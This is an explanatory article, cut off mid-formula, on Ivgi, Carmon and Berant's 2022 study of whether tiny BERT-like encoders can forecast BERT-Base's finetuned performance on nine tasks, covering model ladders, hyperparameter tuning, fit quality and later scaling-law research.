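# "Scaling Laws Under the Microscope": predicting a transformer's performance from much smaller models

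## What the study asked, and the models and tasks it used

A scaling law relates a model's size to its loss or error after training. For language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict words, this relation is often a power law, meaning that whenever the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grows by a given factor, the loss shrinks by a fixed proportion. Someone who cannot afford many large training runs could use such a law to train a few tiny models, draw a line through the results, and predict how a larger model will perform before paying to train it. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, using models of 12,288 to about 6.3 million parameters to predict the performance of one with about 85 million.

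The three researchers, all at Tel-Aviv University, posted a first version in February 2022, revised it in October and published it that December in Findings of EMNLP, the companion volume of a large conference on natural language processing. They wanted to know whether scaling laws appear consistently when models are trained further on particular language tasks, whether the laws already hold at very small sizes, and whether they predict well enough to choose between two ways of building a model. Choosing only requires predicting which candidate will perform better, but the gap is often small, and two predictions that are each off by a couple of percent may well rank the candidates wrongly.

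Developers still want to know whether small models can predict a larger model's performance. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write that after six years scaling laws have not made experiments as cheap as hoped, and that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

### Pretraining, finetuning and encoders

The study uses small models related to BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). These models are trained in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, which is plentiful. In finetuning, a researcher adds a small output layer to the pretrained model and continues training the whole model on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers call such tasks downstream tasks, and each gets its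 own finetuned copy of the model. Finetuning is much cheaper than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues report that, starting from the pretrained model, their finetuning results take at most an hour to produce on a single Cloud TPU, a Google processor for machine learning. A forecast from small models could therefore save money mainly on pretraining.

BERT is an encoder-only transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one, layer by layer, into a list of numbers that also depends on other tokens around it. In an encoder, these numbers can depend on the text on both sides of the token, whereas in a decoder they can depend only on the text before it, which is why a decoder can write text one token at a time. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the usual way to apply an encoder is to add a small classification layer on top and finetune.

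Encoders were an obvious choice for a study of classification and question answering in early 2022, and they suited the tasks. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared encoders and decoders with the same data, architecture and training recipe, and found that encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while decoders did better at generating text. But according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), "large language model" has mainly meant a decoder since ChatGPT appeared. The results therefore concern a different kind of model from today's chat assistants, and Ivgi and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

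### Two ways of hiding words

An encoder sees the whole sentence, so it cannot learn by guessing the next word. Devlin and colleagues instead used masked language modelling (MLM), in which the model learns to recover a random 15% of the tokens from the rest. Because the mask symbol never occurs during finetuning, they replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with it, replaced 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged.

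Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020), in *PMI-Masking*, argued that hiding tokens at random makes too many of them easy to predict. For example, if the word "eigenvalue" is split into the tokens e-igen-val-ue and only "igen" is hidden, the model can guess it from the neighbouring pieces without using the rest of the sentence. To measure the effect, they cut the vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which splits many more words. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, the score of a model trained with random masking fell from 79.3 to 72.8. When they hid whole words together, it fell only from 79.7 to 77.6.

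Set phrases pose the same problem on a larger scale, and for these Levine and colleagues turned to pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w₁w₂) = log [ p(w₁w₂) / ( p(w₁) · p(w₂) ) ]

Here p is the share of a word or word pair in the corpus. Frequency alone would not pick out phrases. In their corpus, "book is" occurs 34,772 times but ranks around 760,000th among word pairs by PMI, while "boolean algebra" occurs 849 times and ranks around 16,000th. For longer runs, they scored every way of splitting the run into shorter pieces and kept the lowest score, so that "Kuala Lumpur is" does not count as a phrase just because "Kuala Lumpur" is one. They collected 800,000 runs of two to five words and masked each run as a unit, still masking 15% of the tokens overall. PMI masking matched the final results of earlier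 methods in about half the training time, and its own final results were better.

That made it a good test case for Ivgi and colleagues. A researcher who had just invented PMI masking and could afford to train only tiny models would want to know whether results from those models were enough to tell which method is better.

### What the slope of a power law means

Write N for the number of parameters and y for the error. A power law is the equation y = c · N^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

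ln y = α · ln N + ln c

which is a straight line. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the measured points should then fall along a line, and α is its slope. Ivgi and colleagues fit the line by least squares on the logarithms. For goodness-of-fit they report R², the share of the variation in the measured points that the fitted line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

The slope determines how much the error falls as the model grows. At a slope of −0.22, roughly the steepest in the study's finetuning results, ten times the parameters multiplies the error by 10^−0.22, or about 0.60. At −0.03, roughly the shallowest, the factor is about 0.93, so a tenfold larger model removes only 7% of the error. If a model with 6.3 million parameters had an error of 0.30, one 13.5 times larger would have an error of about 0.17 with the steep slope and 0.28 with the shallow one.

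Any such line implies that the error rate keeps falling by a fixed proportion, which is impossible if some of the error is irreducible. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a floor that the loss approaches, but the equation above does not. This omission may matter little over a further 14-fold increase in size, but it could matter over several powers of ten. The same text also treats the slope as a local empirical description that may change from one regime to another, rather than as a theorem.

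### What earlier studies had found

The work that made scaling laws famous covered only pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained mostly decoders, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the pretraining loss follows a power law in model size with an exponent of about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The shape of the model hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Their advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data held up less well. Hoffmann and colleagues contradicted it in 2022, and Porian and colleagues later traced the conflict to choices of method that, as Lourie and colleagues point out, distort the results for small models most.

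In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained and finetuned over 200 transformers of 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Pretraining loss tracked model size, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but after finetuning the model's shape mattered a good deal, and a model with a better pretraining loss could do clearly worse on the tasks. They also found that a change that helps at one size may not help at another, and warned against counting on small-scale improvements to carry over. However, they allowed that a general trend may still hold across a very wide range of sizes.

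A year later, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures. A standard transformer with 738 million parameters reached exactly the same pretraining loss as a 2.9-billion-parameter Funnel Transformer, a variant that shortens the text as it passes through the layers. But after finetuning, the standard model scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0.

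Both studies by Tay and colleagues reported downstream results largely as averages over such collections. The older GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) deliberately mixes tasks that have plenty of training data with tasks that have little. An average over tasks like these can rise smoothly while scores on some of them fluctuate or stay flat. Ivgi and colleagues looked at each task separately and used far smaller models than either of those studies.

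### The model ladder

A model ladder is a series of models of increasing size, trained alike, to which one fits the line. Ivgi and colleagues count size as Kaplan and colleagues did, by the formula

N ≈ 12 · L · H²

where L is the number of layers and H their width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token. The 12 comes from adding up the matrices in one layer: 4H² parameters for the attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, and 8H² for the rest.

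The formula leaves out the embeddings, the table that assigns each token its starting list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues got much cleaner lines without them. The omission is large in very small models. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a model of width 32 would have about 960,000 embedding parameters, compared with the 12,288 parameters included in the formula. A model described as having 10,000 parameters therefore has that many in its layers, excluding embeddings.

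Ivgi and colleagues kept the models' shape constant by fixing the ratio of width to depth, H/L, as they added layers. (The published version misprints this ratio as L/H; the first version has it right.) They built one series of models with a ratio of 32 and 1 to 8 layers, running from 12,288 to 6,291,456 parameters, and another with a ratio of 64 and 1 to 5 layers, running from 49,152 to 6,144,000. The target was BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, so its ratio is also 64. It has 84.9 million parameters by this count and 110 million in total. The 84.9 million figure is 13.5 times the size of the largest small model, which the paper rounds to 14.

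Because width grows along with depth, model size grows with the cube of the number of layers, so the sizes are very unevenly spaced. Going from one layer to two makes the model eight times larger, while going from seven to eight makes it only about one and a half times larger. On a logarithmic axis, the one-layer model is therefore far to the left of the others and strongly affects the fitted slope. There is also more reason to distrust this model than the others, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers with fewer than two layers depart from the trend. Ivgi and colleagues therefore report a second set of fits that leaves it out.

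The forecasts of BERT-Base after finetuning come from the eight models with a ratio of 32, but BERT-Base has a ratio of 64. The forecasts therefore extrapolate to a different shape as well as a larger size, and Tay and colleagues had found that shape matters in finetuning.

### The nine tasks

All nine datasets are in English, and none of them tests the writing of text.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Evaluation examples | Metric | Majority-class score |
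|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | 10,570 | F1 | – |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 98,175 | 9,815 | Accuracy | 0.35 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | 0.51 |
| SST-2 | Tell positive from negative film reviews | 67,349 | 872 | Accuracy | 0.51 |
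| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions from school exams | 87,866 | 4,887 | Accuracy | 0.27 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,551 | 1,043 | MCC | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | As SQuAD 1.1, but some questions have no answer in the passage | 130,319 | 11,873 | Best-F1 | – |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 408 | Accuracy | 0.68 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 3,270 | Accuracy | 0.62 |

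Ivgi and colleagues used a random quarter of the MNLI training set to save computing power. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the predicted answer and those of the correct one. Best-F1 is the highest F1 a model could reach if the threshold for declaring a question unanswerable were chosen afterwards. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For each metric, the vertical axis shows one minus its value, so lower is better.

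The majority-class score is what a model gets by always giving the most common answer. On MRPC it is 0.68, an error of 0.32. Models too small to learn the task will score close to 0.68 whatever their size, and a straight line fits poorly when the results for the smallest models are flat.

The evaluation sets also differ in size, which affects how precisely they measure accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time has a sampling error of about two percentage points on MRPC's 408 sentence pairs, and about 0.4 points on MNLI's nearly ten thousand examples. Only some of the nine tasks followed a power law closely, and the three with fewer than 10,000 training examples, CoLA, MRPC and BoolQ, did not.

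## Training and tuning the small models

A line fitted to small models' results can predict a larger model's result only if each model performs close to the best its size allows. Poor training raises a model's error, and if it does so more at some sizes than at others, the line will have the wrong slope. Ivgi and colleagues pretrained every model with the same settings, then searched for finetuning settings separately for each model and task.

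### Pretraining

The training text was a May 2020 dump of English Wikipedia, and each step used a batch of 256 sequences. The learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the parameters, rose to 10⁻⁴ over the first 10,000 steps and then fell steadily, on a schedule that would bring it to zero at step 500,000. Ivgi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that all the models trained with these settings eventually did about as well as models with tuned settings, though some got there faster.

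"Scaling Laws Under the Microscope" uses only one pretraining run for each combination of model and masking method, with a single random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters), because pretraining takes a lot of compute. A run ended early if the loss on the evaluation text had not improved for 1,500 steps in a row, a limit known as the patience.

On logarithmic axes, the final losses fell almost exactly on straight lines. R² exceeded 0.99 for both masking methods and both ratios of width to depth, even though the fits included the one-layer models, which Kaplan and colleagues had found to depart from the trend. The lines for the two ratios cross, so the shape that does better at small sizes may do worse at large ones. An R² of 0.99 still allows errors that matter, because the typical distance from the line is then a tenth of the standard deviation of the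 losses, and losses vary a lot among models that differ 500-fold in size.

### Runs that stopped too early

The lines also helped identify runs that had stopped too early. In several cases, the stopping rule ended a run while its loss was still above the value predicted by the line through the other sizes. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the patience and let training continue, the loss fell to the predicted value. They could not have identified these runs from their loss curves alone, because the curves looked flat.

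Ivgi and colleagues raised the patience from 1,500 steps to 7,500 for BERT-Base, because its loss plateaus for long stretches before dropping again, and the lower patience would have ended training on a plateau. The final loss was still slightly above the fitted line, and they suspect the model was undertrained. Other figures in the paper support this suspicion. Training lasted about 250,000 steps, half the schedule, so the learning rate was still about half its peak when training ended. Their BERT-Base with PMI masking scored about 79 on SQuAD 2.0 and 66 on RACE, while one that Levine and colleagues had trained for a million steps, with a corpus of books added, scored 81.4 and 70.1.

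Two research groups may both report training to convergence but have stopped at very different points. If the learning rate falls to zero, the loss flattens whether or not the model could have learned more. With early stopping, the stopping point depends on the patience setting and the smallest improvement that counts.

Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate to nearly zero at the end of every run cut the squared error of their forecasts by 98%. They also don't have to decide when a run has converged, because each run ends after 32 tokens per parameter.

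Using the line to find unfinished runs is partly circular. A researcher who extends only the runs above the line moves those points onto it and raises R². The effect on the reported fits is unclear, because the main text mentions several runs with raised patience while the appendix calls BERT-Base the only exception to the 1,500-step rule. BERT-Base was not part of the fits. A point above the line may also belong to a fully trained model, if the trend is starting to level off. For BERT-Base, the loss curve was still going down, which suggests that it was undertrained.

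Later work compares whole loss curves instead of final losses. If one divides each curve by its final loss and plots it against the fraction of training completed, curves from models of different sizes can coincide. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that badly scaled settings can visibly break this agreement even when they worsen the scaling law only slightly, so the check is more sensitive than one based on final losses. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, applied the check to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In their 1.8-billion-parameter run, a numerical fault made the curve depart from the shared one well before the loss began to rise. But the method works only with the same number of tokens per parameter and the same learning-rate schedule at every size, and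 runs that end by early stopping do not meet those conditions.

### Finetuning

Finetuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so Ivgi and colleagues used five random seeds for each model and task. They first experimented with seven settings, including batch size, dropout and weight decay. With a batch size of 64 and a learning rate that stayed constant during each run, they could beat the other configurations by tuning only the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training examples). They then searched a grid of these two settings for every combination of model and task. Each run used its full number of epochs, and they kept the checkpoint (saved state of the model) that scored best.

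"Scaling Laws Under the Microscope" selects both settings and checkpoints by the metric it reports, measured on the evaluation examples, and describes no separate test split. The reported scores are therefore somewhat too high, since the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. On MRPC, where the sampling error is about two percentage points, the best of ten equally good settings would score about three points too high if their scores varied independently. The actual inflation is smaller because all the settings are evaluated on the same 408 sentence pairs and tend to fail on the same ones. It also partly cancels out when a forecast is compared with BERT-Base, whose scores were selected the same way.

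Each model size was pretrained with only one seed, so the five finetuning runs per size show how much finetuning varies but not how much pretraining does. To compute confidence intervals, Ivgi and colleagues therefore resampled in two stages. They drew eight model sizes at random with replacement from the eight available, then drew runs within each size and fitted a line, repeating this 1,000 times. An average draw contains only about five different sizes, and about a third of the draws leave out the one-layer model. The resulting intervals are much wider than those from resampling the runs alone, and they show how strongly the line depends on particular models. Measuring how much the models would change with a different seed would require pretraining them again.

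*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, advises against fitting a straight line to logarithms, as Ivgi and colleagues do, because it exaggerates errors at small values. The effect here is probably modest, because even on SQuAD 1.1, which has the steepest slope, the fitted error for the largest model in the series is still about a quarter of that for the smallest.

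### What tuning changed

To see what the search was worth, Ivgi and colleagues also finetuned all the models with the settings used for BERT-Base. The fits compare as follows:

| Task | R² without tuning | R² with tuning | Slope without tuning | Slope with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.830 | 0.998 | −0.30 ± 0.07 | −0.22 ± 0.01 |
| MNLI | 0.933 | 0.971 | −0.10 ± 0.03 | −0.07 ± 0.02 |
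| QNLI | 0.867 | 0.965 | −0.18 ± 0.08 | −0.14 ± 0.05 |
| SST-2 | 0.960 | 0.951 | −0.11 ± 0.02 | −0.10 ± 0.02 |
| RACE | 0.949 | 0.916 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | −0.06 ± 0.02 |
| CoLA | 0.735 | 0.845 | −0.05 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.01 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.765 | 0.797 | −0.08 ± 0.04 | −0.08 ± 0.03 |
| MRPC | 0.740 | 0.763 | −0.07 ± 0.03 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| BoolQ | 0.838 | 0.749 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | −0.03 ± 0.01 |

On SQuAD 1.1, tuning turned a mediocre fit into a nearly perfect one and made the slope much gentler. The untuned settings suited BERT-Base and became less suitable as models differed more from it in size. Small models needed more epochs, for example. Poor settings raise the smallest models' errors by the largest proportion, which lifts the left end of the line and makes it steeper. The steeper line then predicts too low an error for the large model. Over the 13.5-fold increase in size to BERT-Base, a slope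 of −0.30 predicts that 46% of the error will remain, and a slope of −0.22 predicts 56%.

Lourie and colleagues give the standard formula for how much each measurement counts in such a forecast. If u is the logarithm of model size, ū the average of u over the K sizes in the ladder, and u* the value for the target, the weight of size j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

In the prediction of BERT-Base's error from the eight models with a ratio of 32, the one-layer model has a weight of about −0.50, the largest in absolute value. If poor settings make its error 10% too high, the predicted error for BERT-Base comes out about 5% too low. The smallest model therefore affects the prediction about as much as the largest, whose weight is about +0.48.

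Tuning did not help equally on every task. R² rose on six tasks but fell on SST-2, RACE and BoolQ. The fall on SST-2 is tiny and could easily be noise. On BoolQ the error hardly changes with size, so small shifts in a few scores can change R² a good deal. Tuning can also lower R² by making the fitted line less steep, because the points then vary less overall. A lower R² therefore does not show that tuning made the forecasts worse. Still, Ivgi and colleagues rely mainly on SQuAD 1.1 and QNLI when they call tuning at every size crucial. On most of the other tasks, the slopes with and without tuning are equal or differ by less than their margins of error.

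### How many settings a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues studied the same problem in pretraining, with far more runs. They trained decoders on web text, fitted the scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested it on models of up to 268 million. These parameter counts are much higher than those of Ivgi and colleagues, mostly because Lourie and colleagues include the output layer that scores every word in the vocabulary. Their 4-million-parameter model has two layers of width 64. Under the formula of Ivgi and colleagues, it has 98,304 parameters, the same as the second-smallest model in the 2022 ladder. The 134-million-parameter model of Lourie and colleagues has the same depth and width as BERT-Base.

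"Scaling Laws Under the Microscope" drew seven settings at random for each run, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and fitted the scaling law to the best results at each model size. With 4 draws per size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly. Its predictions became accurate only with 256 draws.

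Small models need so many random draws because good combinations of settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of pretraining loss) of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four draws have a 28% chance of including at least one such combination at the small size and a 73% chance at the large one. The number of settings that matter independently also shrinks as models grow, until there is effectively only one. A search that takes 100 runs when two settings matter is estimated to take about 14 when one does and nearly 900 when three do.

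These results concern pretraining loss, for which Ivgi and colleagues had found fixed settings sufficient. Differences in method help reconcile the two findings. Lourie and colleagues sampled settings from very wide ranges, with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, so most of their samples were worse than an experienced researcher's first guess. Ivgi and colleagues chose their settings after some experimenting. They also trained until the loss stopped improving, which gives slow runs time to catch up that training on a fixed number of tokens does not. Lourie and colleagues found that more data alone barely made small models easier to tune, but they tested this only up to 32 tokens per parameter, and the smallest models of Ivgi and colleagues must have passed that point early in training.

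When Li and colleagues trained models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, however, the best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest and 0.001 for the largest, and using a single rate for every size changed the fitted law considerably. The high R² that Ivgi and colleagues found in pretraining does not rule out such an effect in their study. If fixed settings handicap small models by an amount that shrinks smoothly with size, the points can still lie on a straight line, but a steeper one. A larger model will then end up above the line, as BERT-Base did by a small amount. Undertraining may well be the main reason, but without figures for tuned pretraining nobody can tell how much the settings contributed.

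The two studies agree that poor finetuning settings hurt small models most. Ivgi and colleagues do not state how many grid points they tried, so their search is hard to compare with the later study's 4 to 256 random draws. But a grid over two settings needs far fewer runs than a random search over seven.

Even with thorough tuning, a forecast becomes less reliable far beyond the sizes used to fit it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to an independent sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor that the loss approaches. Ivgi and colleagues avoid this source of noise because their equation has no floor.

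## Which tasks followed a power law, and how well BERT-Base was predicted

After finetuning, Ivgi and colleagues had 40 results for each task, from eight model sizes with five seeds each. Through these points they fitted a power law without a floor, in its logarithmic form:

ln(error) = α · ln N + β

where the error is one minus the task's score and β sets the height of the line. To forecast BERT-Base, they entered its 84.9 million parameters and converted the resulting error back into a score.

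For goodness-of-fit, they calculated

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − f(Nᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is a measured error, f(Nᵢ) is the error on the fitted line and ȳ is the average error. All 40 points count separately, so scatter between seeds lowers R² even if the averages lie exactly on the line.

To allow for the single pretraining seed, Ivgi and colleagues resampled in two stages (a two-level bootstrap). This gave wider 95% intervals for the slope than resampling all the points as one pool. The interval widened from [−0.08, −0.05] to [−0.11, −0.04] on SQuAD 2.0, and from [−0.08, −0.07] to [−0.09, −0.06] on MNLI.

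### The nine forecasts

In the table below, a positive relative error means the predicted score was too high. The last column instead gives the gap between the predicted and actual error rates as a share of the actual error rate.

| Task | R² | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error of score | Gap as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.880 | +1.4% | 11% |
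| MNLI | 0.971 | 0.769 | 0.790 | −2.6% | 10% |
| QNLI | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.905 | +1.3% | 13% |
| SST-2 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.906 | −0.2% | 1% |
| RACE | 0.916 | 0.561 | 0.618 | −9.2% | 15% |
| CoLA | 0.845 | 0.305 | 0.369 | −17.5% | 10% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.797 | 0.685 | 0.776 | −11.7% | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.841 | −4.9% | 26% |
| BoolQ | 0.749 | 0.708 | 0.715 | −0.9% | 2% |

On the four tasks with an R² of at least 0.95, the forecasts were off by less than 3%. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that an R² of 0.95 or more is a good sign that a scaling law will predict well.

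The 3% figure would be larger if it were measured on the error rate, which is what the power laws were fitted to. On QNLI, the fitted line predicted that BERT-Base would get 8.3% of the answers wrong, and it got 9.5% wrong, a gap of 1.2 percentage points, or 13% of the actual error rate. CoLA has the largest relative error in the table mainly because its score is low, which makes any gap a larger percentage of it. As a share of the error rate, the CoLA forecast was about as good as the one for MNLI. SQuAD 2.0 had the worst forecast by this measure, with a predicted error of 0.315 and an actual error of 0.224.

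A prediction within 3% of the score can also be easy to make. On SST-2, the eight small models scored between 79.4% and 88.5%, and guessing that BERT-Base would only match the best of them would have missed by 2.3%. The fitted line missed by only a tenth of a point, but some of this precision must be luck, since the sampling error on SST-2's 872 evaluation examples is about one point.

### BERT-Base mostly beat its forecast

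In the paper's reported scores, BERT-Base did better than predicted on seven of the nine tasks and worse only on SQuAD 1.1 and QNLI. Ivgi and colleagues nevertheless write that their predictions were over-optimistic on seven tasks, and take this as a hint that BERT-Base was undertrained. The mistake probably comes from a reversed sign. The paper's formula subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, so a negative result would mean that the prediction was too high, but the published values have the opposite sign.

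BERT-Base's pretraining loss suggests that it may have been undertrained, but the finetuning results do not support this. If it was undertrained, a fully trained version would presumably have beaten the forecasts by more.

Part of the reason may be BERT-Base's shape. It has 12 layers and a width of 768, a width-to-depth ratio of 64. The small models used for the finetuning forecasts have a ratio of 32, which would give a model of BERT-Base's size 19 layers and a width of 608. BERT-Base also has 12 attention heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism) in each layer, while all the small models have 4. In pretraining with MLM, the slope was steeper for models with a ratio of 64 (between −0.19 and −0.17) than for those with a ratio of 32 (between −0.17 and −0.15). A line fitted to models with a ratio of 32 may therefore underestimate a large model with the wider shape. Ivgi and colleagues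 report no finetuning forecasts from small models with a ratio of 64.

Uncertainty about the slope cannot fully explain the gap on SQuAD 2.0. Tilting the line about the middle of the points to the steepest slope in the 95% interval lowers the predicted error for BERT-Base from 0.315 to about 0.27, still well above the actual 0.224. The bootstrap interval accounts for uncertainty in the fitted line, but not for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape.

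### Does a high R² identify the good forecasts?

Ivgi and colleagues repeated the fits without the one-layer model. In a separate test without BERT-Base, they used the models with one to six layers to predict the performance of those with seven and eight.

| Task | R² without one-layer model | Relative error for BERT-Base without one-layer model | Average error on 7- and 8-layer models |
|---|---|---|---|
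| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.995 | +1.1% | 0.6% |
| MNLI | 0.961 | −4.0% | 2.0% |
| QNLI | 0.876 | +0.8% | 2.4% |
| SST-2 | 0.906 | +0.1% | 0.5% |
| RACE | 0.974 | −4.5% | 4.5% |
| CoLA | 0.820 | −12.5% | 8.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.917 | −7.6% | 5.7% |
| MRPC | 0.849 | −3.0% | 2.0% |
| BoolQ | 0.669 | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Without the one-layer model, the forecasts improved on every task except MNLI, but the 0.95 rule no longer worked. The forecasts for RACE and MNLI were off by 4% or more despite an R² above 0.95, while those for QNLI, SST-2 and BoolQ were off by less than 1% with lower R² values. A useful rule should still hold when one of eight models is removed. This rule was also derived from the same nine tasks it is supposed to sort, and SST-2 passed it by only 0.001 in the original fit. With PMI masking, SST-2's R² was 0.93, below the threshold, and the CoLA forecast was correct to two decimal places despite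 an R² of 0.75.

BoolQ is the clearest example of an accurate prediction despite a low R². Its scores do not rise steadily with model size, and most are close to the majority-class score of 0.62. The fitted line explains little of this small variation, so R² is low, but the prediction is still nearly right because the scores vary so little. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that BoolQ follows a scaling law.

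Errors on the seven- and eight-layer models were a better warning of poor BERT-Base forecasts than R² was. These models are only 1.6 and 2.4 times larger than the six-layer model, but the forecasts for CoLA, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE already missed by 4.5% or more. The same three tasks had the largest errors for BERT-Base, in the same order. MRPC and BoolQ had lower R² than all three, although their forecasts were better. Nine tasks are too few to establish a rule, but holding back the largest small models requires no extra training and directly tests whether the fit predicts larger models.

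### Why some tasks fit poorly

Ivgi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor fits and tested two of them, at least in part.

One explanation for a poor fit is that a model may need to reach a certain size before it can learn a task at all. Below that size, its score stays near chance, which makes the fitted line too flat and the forecast for a large model too low. Leaving out the one-layer model raised R² from 0.916 to 0.974 on RACE, from 0.797 to 0.917 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.763 to 0.849 on MRPC, and the forecasts for all three improved. These increases support this explanation because removing the smallest model also narrows the range of sizes from 512-fold to 64-fold, which would normally lower R². The narrower range alone may explain why R² fell from 0.965 to 0.876 on QNLI.

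For MRPC, the refitted line still included two models that had learned little or nothing, because only models with at least four layers, or about 786,000 parameters, did significantly better than chance. A fit to the five larger models would have been more informative, although five sizes spanning only an eightfold range do not determine a slope very well.

Ivgi and colleagues also tested whether the choice of metric could explain a poor fit. SQuAD 2.0 has more training examples than SQuAD 1.1 but a much poorer fit. Unlike SQuAD 1.1, it includes unanswerable questions and is scored with Best-F1. When they scored the models finetuned on SQuAD 2.0 with ordinary F1 on the answerable questions only, R² rose from 0.797 to 0.915. The interval for the slope moved from [−0.11, −0.04] to [−0.27, −0.20], close to that of SQuAD 1.1.

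This is good evidence that the scoring method matters, but the test changed both the metric and the set of questions, so it cannot separate their effects. Both probably contribute. With Best-F1, a model that has learned nothing can get credit for all the unanswerable questions by calling every question unanswerable. The weakest models would then score similarly, much as models below a critical size do.

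Fitting the loss on the evaluation examples instead of the score lowered R² by over 10% on average, because a single example that the model gets wrong with high confidence can raise the loss even while accuracy improves.

The other two explanations are conjectures. Ivgi and colleagues note that R² was below 0.85 on all three tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. But two of these, MRPC and CoLA, also have small evaluation sets, which add noise. SQuAD 2.0 has the most training data of all and still fitted poorly. Finetuning on random subsets of a large dataset, such as 5,000 examples from MNLI, would have tested whether having less training data worsens the fit.

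"Scaling Laws Under the Microscope" also suggests that a task fits a power law better if it resembles pretraining. Sentiment classification, for example, can be rewritten as filling in the last word of "The sentiment in this review is", whereas RACE asks the model to choose among several answers. This criterion is loose, since a yes-or-no question from BoolQ can be rewritten as a fill-in-the-blank sentence just as easily. RACE is also a weak example, because it had the second-best fit of the nine tasks when the one-layer model was left out.

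A later experiment shows that a task's resemblance to pretraining can greatly affect the score itself. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) took a 150-million-parameter encoder that they had pretrained by masking and trained it further to spot words that another model had swapped in. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other GLUE tasks rose by only half a point. Spotting a word that does not belong is close to the CoLA task of judging whether a sentence is acceptable. The experiment used only one model size, so it does not show whether CoLA scores would also follow a straighter line across sizes.

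### Later evidence from larger models

Later work on decoders found that many tasks do not scale smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined published results on 46 tasks and found predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The share is close to the 2022 study's four in nine, but the two figures measure different things, because the decoders answered from a few examples in the prompt, without finetuning, and the curves related their scores to pretraining loss instead of model size.

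In the same analysis, BoolQ appeared to have no trend in one set of models, but a trend emerged in another set that covered a wider range of losses. The flat BoolQ scores of the small encoders may likewise be the start of a curve that rises later. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the early part of a training run, without assuming any formula. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves. BoolQ had the largest error of the ten standard benchmarks they list separately, at 5.3 points, so it is apparently hard to predict once its scores start to move.

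A more favourable result for direct forecasts comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained decoders of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α

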